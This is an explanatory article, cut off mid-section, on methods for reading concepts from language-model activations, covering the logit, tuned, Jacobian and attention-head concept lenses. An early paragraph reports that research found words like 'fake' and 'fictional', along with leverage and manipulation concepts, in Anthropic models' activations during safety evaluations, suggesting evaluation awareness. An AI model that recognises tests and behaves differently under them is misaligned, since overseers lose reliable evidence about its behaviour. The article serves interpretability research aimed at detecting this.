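# Reading concepts from model activations: lenses built from weights, trained probes and sparse dictionaries

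## What it means to read a concept from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To predict the next word, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and each position in the text. Activations can carry information that doesn't appear in the output. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, have developed several methods for reading this information. Such a method, called a reader, takes an activation and returns the concepts it carries, such as "spiders".

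Much of the interest in reading concepts from activations comes from safety work. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of Anthropic models during safety evaluations and found words related to leverage, manipulation and panic, even where the outputs did not make them explicit. Sometimes the words were "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being evaluated. How far such a finding can be trusted depends on how the reading method works and on what exactly is being claimed.

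### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, and that vector starts off the residual stream at the token's position. The layers then work on the stream one after another. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these computes an update from the current vector and adds it back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after layer ℓ as a plain sum,

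h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the starting vector and the other terms are the updates. An activation at layer 20 is therefore the original token plus everything that the first twenty layers have written on top of it.

Attention blocks are the only parts that move information from one position to another. Each block has several heads that run in parallel. A head's query and key weights determine which earlier positions it attends to and how strongly. Its value and output weights, multiplied together, form the OV matrix, which determines what the head copies. The head multiplies the activation at the attended position by this matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The OV matrix is the same for every text, so researchers can study it without running the model. Each head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while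 the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. The MLP applies a nonlinear function at each position separately.

Normalization and the unembedding matrix also matter for reading. Normalization rescales the vector before each block and once more at the end. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this operation into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a single scale factor that varies with the input. This factor is mostly harmless when ranking tokens, because it multiplies every score by the same amount. The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the final vector gives that token's score, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. Every transformer therefore has a built-in reader at the last layer, but not at earlier layers.

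### Concepts as directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. By this definition, "financial institution" is a concept but the word "bank" is not, because it can also mean the side of a river. The definition also allows for concepts that a network uses but people have no word for.

The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per concept. Some neurons do behave that way, but many respond strongly to several things that have nothing to do with one another. Most researchers therefore work with directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the vector, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to such a pattern. On the strong version of the hypothesis an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

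h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

in which each φ is the direction of one concept and each α its strength in the present text. The dot product of h with φ measures the strength, at least approximately, and adding more of φ to the activation should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman".

These directions don't have to line up with the individual numbers in the vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The directions can also change from layer to layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a layer can keep a concept in any direction that the next steps can use, and that the direction has to agree with W_U only near the end of the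 network. This accounts for much of the difficulty in reading a model's middle layers.

It is unclear how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which all concepts are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, since models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and some place numbers along a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute because any failure can count as an exception. Whether researchers find a linear direction also depends on which concept they look for. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but reached 99 per cent when distinguishing "my" discs from "yours". Lee and colleagues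 also note that the mathematical arguments for linear directions cover only the final layer, while experiments keep finding the clearest directions in the middle layers. They conclude that a claim about linearity has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and set of texts.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also distinguish two meanings of "direction". It can mean a vector that one adds to an activation or a vector that one uses to measure an activation. These are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. If someone stretches activation space along one axis and adjusts the weights to compensate, the added vector has to stretch along that axis too, while the measuring vector has to shrink along it to keep the measurement the same. So the direction that best detects "spider"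 in an activation need not be the one that best inserts it.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a dot product can read concepts from a deep, nonlinear network because parts of the architecture are linear. OV matrices and W_U are linear maps, so whatever passes through them depends only on the activation's projection onto certain fixed directions. If "France" is to have the same effect through such a map whether the text mentions Paris or Marseille, the two activations must have the same projection, however much they differ elsewhere. The information then sits in a subspace that does not change with context, and a linear reader can find it there. The argument is sound, but it covers only features that a linear map can already recover, which is part of the paper's definition of a "communicable" feature. It leaves out what passes through the query and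 key weights or through nonlinear gating, and it does not show that the subspace is a single direction. An experiment in the same paper is perhaps stronger evidence that linear structure arises because the output layer is linear, since the structure seems to become optional when that layer is nonlinear. The researchers trained a small transformer on modular division with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear classifier on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In some training runs linear structure appeared anyway, and in those runs the classifier also succeeded.

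### How would one see "spider"?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the Anthropic models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The natural way to reach that answer is to identify the animal as a spider, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the output. But the model may instead go straight from "webs" and "legs" to "8" without representing the animal at all. The output would be the same either way, so any evidence of which happened would be in the activations. There is one activation for each token at each layer, and each is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

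Different readers produce different results even for this example. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran a close variant of the prompt through Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" appeared at layer 29, while the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24.

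The readers can be ordered by what each needs beyond the model's weights. The logit lens needs nothing else. It applies the final normalization and W_U directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. A head concept lens adds up the OV matrices of attention heads that copy word meanings, which requires finding those heads first. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found them by testing every head on prompts built from 1,024 multi-token words and names. The Jacobian lens corrects for the later layers with an average of the model's derivatives, computed on ordinary unlabelled text. A tuned lens needs both text and training. For each layer, it learns a linear map plus an offset that best predicts the model's final output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also trains on activations from unlabelled text, but it learns a large dictionary of directions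 and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A linear probe is a classifier for one chosen concept, and it needs examples labelled by whether that concept is present.

| Reader | Needed beyond the weights | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | A ranking of vocabulary tokens |
| Head concept lens | Prompts for selecting the heads | A ranking of vocabulary tokens |
| Jacobian lens | Unlabelled text for the derivatives | A ranking of vocabulary tokens |
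| Tuned lens | Unlabelled text and training | A ranking of vocabulary tokens |
| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled text, training, and names for the dictionary entries afterwards | A few active dictionary entries |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples and training | A score for one concept |

The order shows where a researcher's expectations can enter, but it doesn't rank the methods by quality. A probe for "spider" is useful only if the researcher already suspects that the model is representing spiders, whereas a lens ranks the whole vocabulary and may turn up a word that nobody thought of. A lens is limited to that vocabulary, though, so it handles concepts poorly if they take several tokens to write or have no name. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this limit, but somebody then has to work out what its entries mean.

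People often call the first three readers in the table weight-derived, but the label is a matter of degree. Only the logit lens comes from the weights alone. A head concept lens is made entirely of weights, but they were selected using data. The Jacobian lens depends on data more directly, because the derivatives of a nonlinear network change with the text that runs through it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged them across a thousand prompts. According to *U-Space* (2026), they found that a lens from ten prompts already did better than the established alternatives and that further prompts added less and less. This suggests that the amount of text matters little, but doesn't show how much the kind of text matters. Even a tuned lens uses the model's own W_U as its last step. A workable definition is that a weight-derived lens uses no concept labels and no training objective. *Residual Streams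 Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) draws much the same contrast between the derivatives in a Jacobian lens and the supervised map in a tuned one. The distinction matters because training pulls a reader towards whatever its objective measures. For example, training a map to predict the final output encourages it to show "8" early and skip "spider".

### Present, used, or ready to say

If a reader returns "spider", that could mean that the information is present in the activation, that the model uses it to reach "8", or that the model could put it into words if asked. These claims need different evidence, but published work often conflates them.

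The weakest claim is that a concept is present in the activations. In the formal definition that Lee and colleagues propose, a concept is linearly present at a layer if some linear map recovers it from the activations there with an error below a stated tolerance. The restriction to linear maps matters because a powerful enough classifier could work out "spider" from any activation that preserved the phrase "the animal that spins webs". A linear map is less able to do this, so its success makes it more likely that the model itself worked out the answer. Still, a probe's high score shows only that the information can be extracted.

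Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention. Researchers change the concept inside the activation, let the model continue, and check whether the output changes to match, as it did when Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant". A result on one task may not hold for another. In another experiment, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and tested it on four tasks. The Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in all four. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text, so in those two tasks it did not depend on the concept the lens had shown.

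The Jacobian lens is meant to detect a model's readiness to say something, which is another separate property. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations on a user's message, and told the model that someone might have planted a thought. In most trials the model named the planted word when asked for it, and did not say it earlier.

A model can also use information that is not in this sayable form. The same researchers had the model continue text broken into lines of roughly equal length. It broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some running count of characters, but no number appeared in the lens anywhere in the prompt. Anyone relying on the lens alone would have concluded that the model was not keeping count. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the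 model answered "46". Changing the count as the lens represents it, from the forties to the sixties, changed the answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks.

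## Reading with the model's output weights: the logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an activation from an earlier layer ("logit" is the usual name for a token's score). The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, activations of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then increasingly good guesses at the next token, which were often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. For example, after the words "model with 175", the intermediate layers gave "million" and the final prediction was a comma, while the actual text continued with "billion".

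With norm standing for the final normalization, the reading of an activation h is

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. It keeps the tokens in the same order, so anyone who only wants the top ten tokens can leave it out.

The logit lens ignores everything that the later layers add, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues make explicit in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). If u is the sum of these additions, the model's real output is softmax(W_U norm(h + u)), and the lens sets u to zero. It therefore gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing, not a list of what the activation contains. *PatchLens* (2026), on explaining such tools to non-experts, warns that this can lead to misreadings,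 because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model relies on may never rank near the top. The 2020 post already had an example of the second problem. In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens until the very last layers. To copy the word, the model must have kept it in some form that the lens did not show.

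The method is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist points out, one could build a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the lens would return garbage. This is less likely in real transformers because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the coordinates stay the same unless something changes them. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

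This explains why the lens finds early predictions of the next token, but not why it finds an intermediate concept such as "spider", which the model is not about to output. Neel Nanda offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" because later steps may need it. In some other text, "basketball" would be the next word. If the model uses one direction for the concept in both cases, that direction will lie partly along the row for "basketball" in W_U. Nanda argues from first principles and still finds it surprising that applying W_U directly works as well as it does.

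### A toy example

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the vocabulary has only two tokens. The row of W_U for "spider" is (1, 0) and the row for "eight" is (0, 1). Partway through the prompt about the animal that spins webs, a middle layer produces the activation h = (0.2, 1.0). The score for "spider" is 0.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 0 = 0.2, and the score for "eight" is 0.2 × 0 + 1.0 × 1 = 1.0. Softmax turns these scores into 31 and 69 per cent, so the lens's top token is "eight". The example omits normalization because it would multiply both scores by the same factor.

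If the middle layer uses the same coordinates as W_U, the reading is correct and the model already has its answer. But the two axes are only guaranteed to have these meanings at the end of the network. Suppose this layer stores "spider" along the second axis, and later layers move it to the first. Then the activation mostly carries "spider", and the lens gives the wrong concept. The numbers are identical in both cases, so we can only tell them apart by knowing what the later layers do to each direction. The Jacobian lens estimates this.

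In a real model, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a mismatch is at least easy to recognise, because it usually produces fragments rather than a plausible wrong word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose intermediate step is "Mars". In the upper layers, the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red". Below about 58 per cent of the model's depth, it showed "vah", "valea" and "general".

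### Why early layers read badly

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how late in a model the lens's readings become usable. Billa gave models prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and counted how often the lens ranked the right answer first. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, accuracy was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of prompt and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. It peaked at 71 per cent for sequences such as the days of the week, but at only 28 per cent for geography. Accuracy was higher in other models, reaching 99.5 per cent on arithmetic at layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

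Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the activations before decoding. It got over 90 per cent of the sequences right as early as layer 5, and Billa concludes that the answers are present long before the lens can show them. This is doubtful, because the network probably learned to supply some of the answers itself. It scored 100 per cent on the geography prompts, while Gemma answered only 60 per cent of them correctly.

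The early readings are poor partly because W_U is fitted to activations at the end of the model, and the coordinates change between layers, as in the toy example. Belrose and colleagues looked for this change in Pythia 12B, an open model, by comparing how the numbers in the activations vary together at different layers. These patterns differed more between layers that were further apart, and they often changed sharply just before the output.

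Activations also often have a few "rogue" dimensions whose values vary far more than the rest, and these are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison from there on. The final normalization and W_U were trained on vectors with the last layer's outliers, and an earlier activation may have different ones. Setting u to zero creates a similar mismatch. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every activation, the output step will have come to depend on it, but the lens leaves it out.

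The logit lens is also biased towards particular tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text and compared it with the average for the model's real output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match for every token. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the gap between the outputs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the smallest they used, and the 12-billion-parameter one was 0.0068 bits.

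The direction of this bias depends on the model and the layer, although people often describe it as a bias towards frequent words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the logit lens gave common tokens much too little probability in early layers. Its top choice there usually came from outside the thousand most common tokens, probably because nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside them. In GPT-2, however, frequency does seem to make the lens look more accurate than it is. The output step adds an amount to each token's score that doesn't depend on the activation, and *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a forum post by a self-described beginner, reports that this amount has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the median rank of the correct token at the first layer from 43 to 910, so much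 of the lens's apparent success at that layer came from a preference for common words.

The lens can give a word a high score regardless of the input, which can be mistaken for evidence that the model has detected that concept. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applied the lens to a language model of 743 billion parameters with an adapter that let it process images. On pictures that contained a cat and no dog, the lens scored "dog" above "cat" on the cat's part of the image until about layer 45. Someone who looked only at those pictures would have concluded that the model had detected a dog. A simple precaution is to compare a word's score with its score on inputs where the concept is absent, and to ignore words that score highly everywhere.

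### Models on which the lens fails

The logit lens fails almost completely on some models. By 2021 nostalgebraist had found that it extracted little of use from the GPT-Neo family. Keeping the model's last layer in the calculation instead of skipping it helped only in part, and the results for GPT-Neo-2.7B still made no sense before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens also failed on BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top token was often just the input token at that position. This failure is harder to spot than a string of fragments, because an input word looks like a sensible concept. If the lens shows "spider" at the word "spider", the result may reflect only the input.

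How well the logit lens works still varies between models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times, using prompts that told them to think of a sport without naming it. In the middle of one model, the logit lens returned punctuation fragments with probabilities of about 0.001, while the Jacobian lens showed the sport at 0.54. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens showed the right word throughout, but only weakly. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* found that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at late layers of three smaller Qwen models. Success on one model is therefore weak evidence that the logit lens will work on another, so it makes sense to try it on a few prompts with known answers before relying on it.

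Where the lens works, its readings have some practical value. Billa compared 24 pairs of contrasting concepts across five models. The higher the lens's peak accuracy for a pair, the more the model's output changed when Billa added the corresponding direction to its activations, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that the lens finds directions the model uses in its computation, because adding a direction that points towards a token's row in W_U tends to raise that token's score whatever role the direction plays in the model.

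### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to repair these faults. Instead of setting the missing sum u to zero, they replaced it with an offset b_ℓ, learned separately for each layer, which can stand in for what the later layers add on average. They also multiplied the activation by a learned matrix A_ℓ, which can rotate and rescale the layer's coordinates to match those of the final layer. A matrix plus an offset is an affine map, and the rest of the procedure stays the same:

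tuned lens_ℓ(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)).

Training changes only A_ℓ and b_ℓ and leaves the model as it is. At each position in a body of ordinary text, it compares the model's final probabilities, p, with the lens's probabilities, q, by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log (p(v) / q(v)),

where v runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and it is large when q gives little probability to a token that p favours. Training looks for the map that makes the average divergence as small as possible. Because the target is the model's own output, mistakes included, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

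By this objective, the tuned lens clearly succeeded. It had much less bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B and gave readable predictions from that model's early layers. Its predictions were closer to the real text on all the model families Belrose and colleagues tested, including BLOOM. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked with little loss on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. To check that the lens depends on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues removed directions from the activations of Pythia 410M one at a time. The directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to be those that most affected the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18). This is good evidence that the lens does not depend on irrelevant parts of the activation, but it does not show whether the lens assigns the right word to a direction.

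More recent work also finds gains from learned lenses, mostly in the middle layers. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in those layers from 5–8 per cent to 30–36 per cent. On a task where the model had to get from "best" to "worst", the tuned lens showed the relevant processing six layers earlier than the logit lens did. Billa found a smaller shift of two to five layers.

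### Why it gives the answer too soon

An earlier reading is not necessarily better. If the toy activation carries "spider" and the model later outputs "eight", training penalises the tuned lens for correctly reading "spider". Better training therefore makes the lens skip the intermediate step more reliably. Nanda makes the same point about fitted maps in general. Such a map gives the best estimate of the final layer's contents from the current activation, so it picks up the results of computation that the model has not yet done.

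Gurnee and colleagues saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt about Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the model's depth onwards. When the model read the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the lens showed the next letter, and on a poem it showed whitespace, because a line break came next. Intermediate words such as "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in the ranking, below predictions of the output. The tuned lens was the best of the three lenses at predicting the model's output at every layer, but it recovered fewer known intermediate steps than the plain logit lens. Barez and colleagues describe both the logit lens and the tuned lens as tools for finding what a model is likely to predict, not what it is computing.

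In the early layers the tuned lens has a different problem. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the logit lens over roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The two lenses assigned each token nearly parallel directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but their readings were very different. Removing the offset b_ℓ reduced the divergence between the readings to nearly zero. The matrix A_ℓ therefore had almost no effect at these layers, and the tuned lens's whole advantage in prediction came from the offset, which is the same for every input. An early reading from this lens mostly reflects which tokens the model tends to output in general, with almost no information about the text it is processing.

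This matters for claims that rest on early tuned-lens readings. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to argue that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them later. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They defend the lens by showing that its average probability for each token matches the model's. But a lens that ignored its input would also pass this test. If the lens's output q has to be the same for every text, the q that minimises the average KL divergence is the model's average output. The lens's top token would then always be a very common one.

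In another check, which is harder to dismiss, they retrained the lens, reducing the influence of the word "the" on the objective by a factor of a thousand. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. It is unclear whether Pythia really starts from frequent words, because nobody has published the offset analysis for the lenses that Gupta and colleagues used.

### A test on images

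Many models now accept images as well as text. An image encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector, and a connector maps that vector into the language model's activation space, where the layers process it like any other token. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested how well different methods read these visual tokens. They showed GPT-5 the patch and the top five words from each method, and asked whether any of the words fitted. Its answers matched those of human annotators 84 per cent of the time.

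In the lower layers, the logit lens produced a fitting word for fewer than a quarter of the visual tokens in each of the nine combinations of language model and image encoder. Krojer and colleagues also trained a tuned lens for four of these combinations, using 2,000 images. The figures are the percentage of visual tokens with a fitting word, averaged over layers.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
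|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo 7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens raised the score by 1.8 points in one case and lowered it in the other three. With OLMo and CLIP, it improved scores at the early layers but scored 31 to 44 points below the logit lens at layers 24 to 31.

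The training target is a likely cause. These systems learn to write captions, and their training doesn't reward sensible next-token predictions at image-patch positions. A tuned lens trained to match the output there may be matching something close to noise. The lens may also have had too little training, since 2,000 images supply about 1.15 million visual tokens, while the recipe of Belrose and colleagues uses about 65 million text tokens.

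LatentLens, the method that did best, looks for the stored activations most similar to the one being read, instead of using W_U. The store holds activations from several layers of the language model, recorded as it read about three million short image descriptions. The difference is clear on pictures of printed words. For a patch showing "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. The margin in the table probably overstates the advantage somewhat, because a store built from image descriptions mostly contains words that suit images. Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether the readings are related to what the model then writes.

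## Reading with attention-head weights

The logit lens and the tuned lens both treat an activation as an early version of the model's output. Attention-head weights provide another way to read activations. A head that copies information from one position to another must first extract it from an activation, and anyone with the model's weights can reuse the matrix that does this.

### Why a copying head contains a reader

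Given the text "I hear the cardinals! I hear the", a model may well continue with "cardinals". Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits that word into the tokens "card" and "inals". The activation at "inals" carries the word's meaning, spelling and grammar, along with some predictions about what comes next. In the slides *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) considers what a head would do if all its attention fell on this token. The query and key weights would no longer matter, and the head would add OV h to the residual stream, where h is the activation at "inals".

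If this addition passes on the word's meaning, and not only its spelling, then OV h must contain that meaning. OV is a fixed matrix, so it must preserve the meaning when it is applied to h. It must also discard much of the rest of h, because each head in Llama-2-7b maps an activation of 4,096 numbers through a 128-dimensional space. The head therefore contains a linear reader for meaning, although nobody trained it as one.

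This doesn't guarantee a clean reading. Other information may come through along with the meaning, and the result is in a form that suits the later layers, but W_U may not decode that form well.

### Finding the heads that copy meanings

Researchers already knew of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that came next in the earlier occurrence and copying it. Feucht and colleagues call these token induction heads and looked for a second type, concept induction heads, which copy whole words.

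Their search tests one head at a time. They run the model on the repeating prompt about cardinals and record the head's output at the last position. Then they run it on a prompt that also ends in "I hear the" but doesn't mention cardinals, and replace the head's output with the recorded one. If "card" becomes more likely, the head copies something. To find out whether it copies the whole word, they check whether "inals" also becomes more likely after "card". A head that copied only "card" should not raise the probability of "inals".

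This gives each head two scores. The concept copying score is the average rise in the probability of a word's second token:

concept score = average of [P(second token, with substitution) − P(second token, without)].

The token copying score is the rise for the next token on sequences of random tokens, which have no meaning to copy. Random tokens are necessary because either type of head could raise "card" on a real word. As a check, Feucht and colleagues also measured the rise for the second of two random tokens. The effects were weaker, which suggests that concept heads don't simply copy several tokens in a row.

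The scores are very small. The highest-scoring concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011, and the second-highest raised it by about a tenth of that. Below the top head, the ranking of dozens of heads therefore depends on probability changes of about 0.0001 or less, so the ranking needs support from other experiments.

The evidence for this is fairly good. Feucht and colleagues removed the top-ranked heads by replacing their outputs with their average over ordinary documents, then gave Llama-2-7b lists of words to translate, copy or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Without the concept heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy word for word. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. It could copy ordinary English words after either removal,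 since both types of head can do this. When asked to copy a full sentence without its top 32 token heads, the model paraphrased, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times".

In another experiment, they took the outputs of the top concept heads while the model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They put these outputs into a prompt that asked for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese, and the model answered with the Chinese word for "child". When they transferred the outputs of 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, this worked almost 40 per cent of the time, which Feucht notes is close to the model's normal accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese. Together, the concept heads seem to carry a word's meaning separately from its language.

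### The concept lens and the token lens

To build a head concept lens, Feucht and colleagues add up the OV matrices of the top k concept heads, with k = 80, the number at which the translation experiment worked best:

L = OV_1 + OV_2 + … + OV_80.

They multiply an activation by this one matrix and decode the product as the logit lens would:

concept lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(L h)).

The same sum over the top token heads gives the token lens. Neither lens needs training, and once the heads are ranked, each reading takes only one more matrix multiplication than the logit lens.

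The 80 heads come from many layers, so the lens applies, for example, a matrix from layer 20 to an activation from layer 10, which never happens in the model. If the heads were all in one layer, L h would be exactly what they would jointly write if they all attended to h. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, justify summing across layers by its success in earlier work, and suggest that activations may be interchangeable across the middle layers. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the evidence that coordinates drift from layer to layer, although the drift may be slow enough in the middle of the network not to matter much.

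In the clearest demonstration, Feucht and colleagues placed the word "cardinals" in three prompts and applied the concept lens to the activation at "inals" at every layer of Llama-2-7b. The lens returned words about sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. The token was the same each time, so the difference must come from information the activation carries from the context.

According to posts by Feucht (2025), the token lens shows the current token, whereas the logit lens applied to the same activation shows predictions of the next one. For "inals" in a sentence about birdwatching, we should therefore expect the logit lens to return candidates for the following word, the token lens to return "inals" or something spelled like it, and the concept lens to return words about birds. All three readings are valid because the activation carries all three kinds of information, and each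 matrix picks out a different part.

Like the logit lens, the concept lens can't name a word that takes several tokens to write, so the user has to infer "cardinals" from related single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) introduces a newer method, also called Concept Lens, to address this. The newer method uses the language model itself to build a representation of each candidate phrase, and ranks the candidates against the activation. It can distinguish concepts that begin with the same token. Its main limitation is that it can't choose a concept that is missing from its candidates.

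### A test with vector arithmetic

Three examples with "cardinals" are too few to show how reliably the concept lens isolates meaning. For a larger test, Feucht, Wallace and Bau used the arithmetic that researchers had applied to word vectors. If a model represents the relation between a capital and its country consistently, then Athens − Greece + China should be close to Beijing.

They ran each word through Llama-2-7b after a fixed opening, "She travelled to", and took the activation at the word's last token from a chosen layer. They multiplied each activation by L and computed

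L h(Athens) − L h(Greece) + L h(China).

The model passed if L h(Beijing) was the nearest vector among those for all the words in the task. Accuracy was 80 per cent with the concept lens and 47 per cent with the raw activations. The lens did about as well as the model itself did at naming the answer when given five examples. On analogies of spelling and grammar, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, Feucht and colleagues report about 80 per cent for the token lens and about 30 per cent for raw activations.

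As a control, the OV matrices of all the heads in the model were summed. This did worse than the selected heads on most tasks, which suggests that the gain depends on which heads are used. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, though, selecting heads worked no better than using all of them. The split between the two lenses otherwise made sense. The concept lens did well on capitals and family relations, the token lens did well on spelling changes, and both could turn singular nouns into plurals.

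Some tasks can't work in any space. With opposites, the method requires

possible − impossible = impossible − possible,

which holds only if the two words have the same vector. Relations in which many words share one partner have a similar problem. If the difference between "remember" and its first letter, R, has to equal the difference between "rabbit" and R, then "remember" and "rabbit" must coincide. Failures on such tasks are evidence against the parallelogram, not against the lens. Other errors are harder to explain, for example on present participles, where the nearest vector was often one of the three words in the sum.

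The sum of 80 OV matrices has full rank, so strictly speaking it removes no direction, although Feucht had expected to find a "semantic subspace", a small set of directions that hold only meaning. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers kept only the matrix's 256 strongest directions out of 4,096, so the matrix behaves as if it read from a much smaller space. If the discarded directions had held only interference, removing them might have improved accuracy.

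The 80 per cent comes from an arithmetic test that picks the nearest vector from a limited list of words, without decoding anything into the vocabulary. It shows that the selected weights preserve relations between meanings better than raw activations do, which is a reason to trust the concept lens somewhat more. The test doesn't measure how often the lens's top token correctly names what an activation carries.

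### Head-level readers that need training

The concept lens merges many heads into one reader for activations. Two other methods decode each head's output separately to find what it contributes. Both involve training, and they differ in a way that matters when distinguishing information the model uses from information that is only present.

The older one is AttentionLens, from *Attention Lens* (2023). Before a head writes to the residual stream, it holds a short vector z, which the model's output weights W_O then expand to full size. AttentionLens ignores W_O. For each head it learns a new map M and an offset c, and decodes

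softmax(W_U norm(M z + c)),

with M and c trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. The method saw little use at first: *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) reports trained lenses only for GPT-2 Small.

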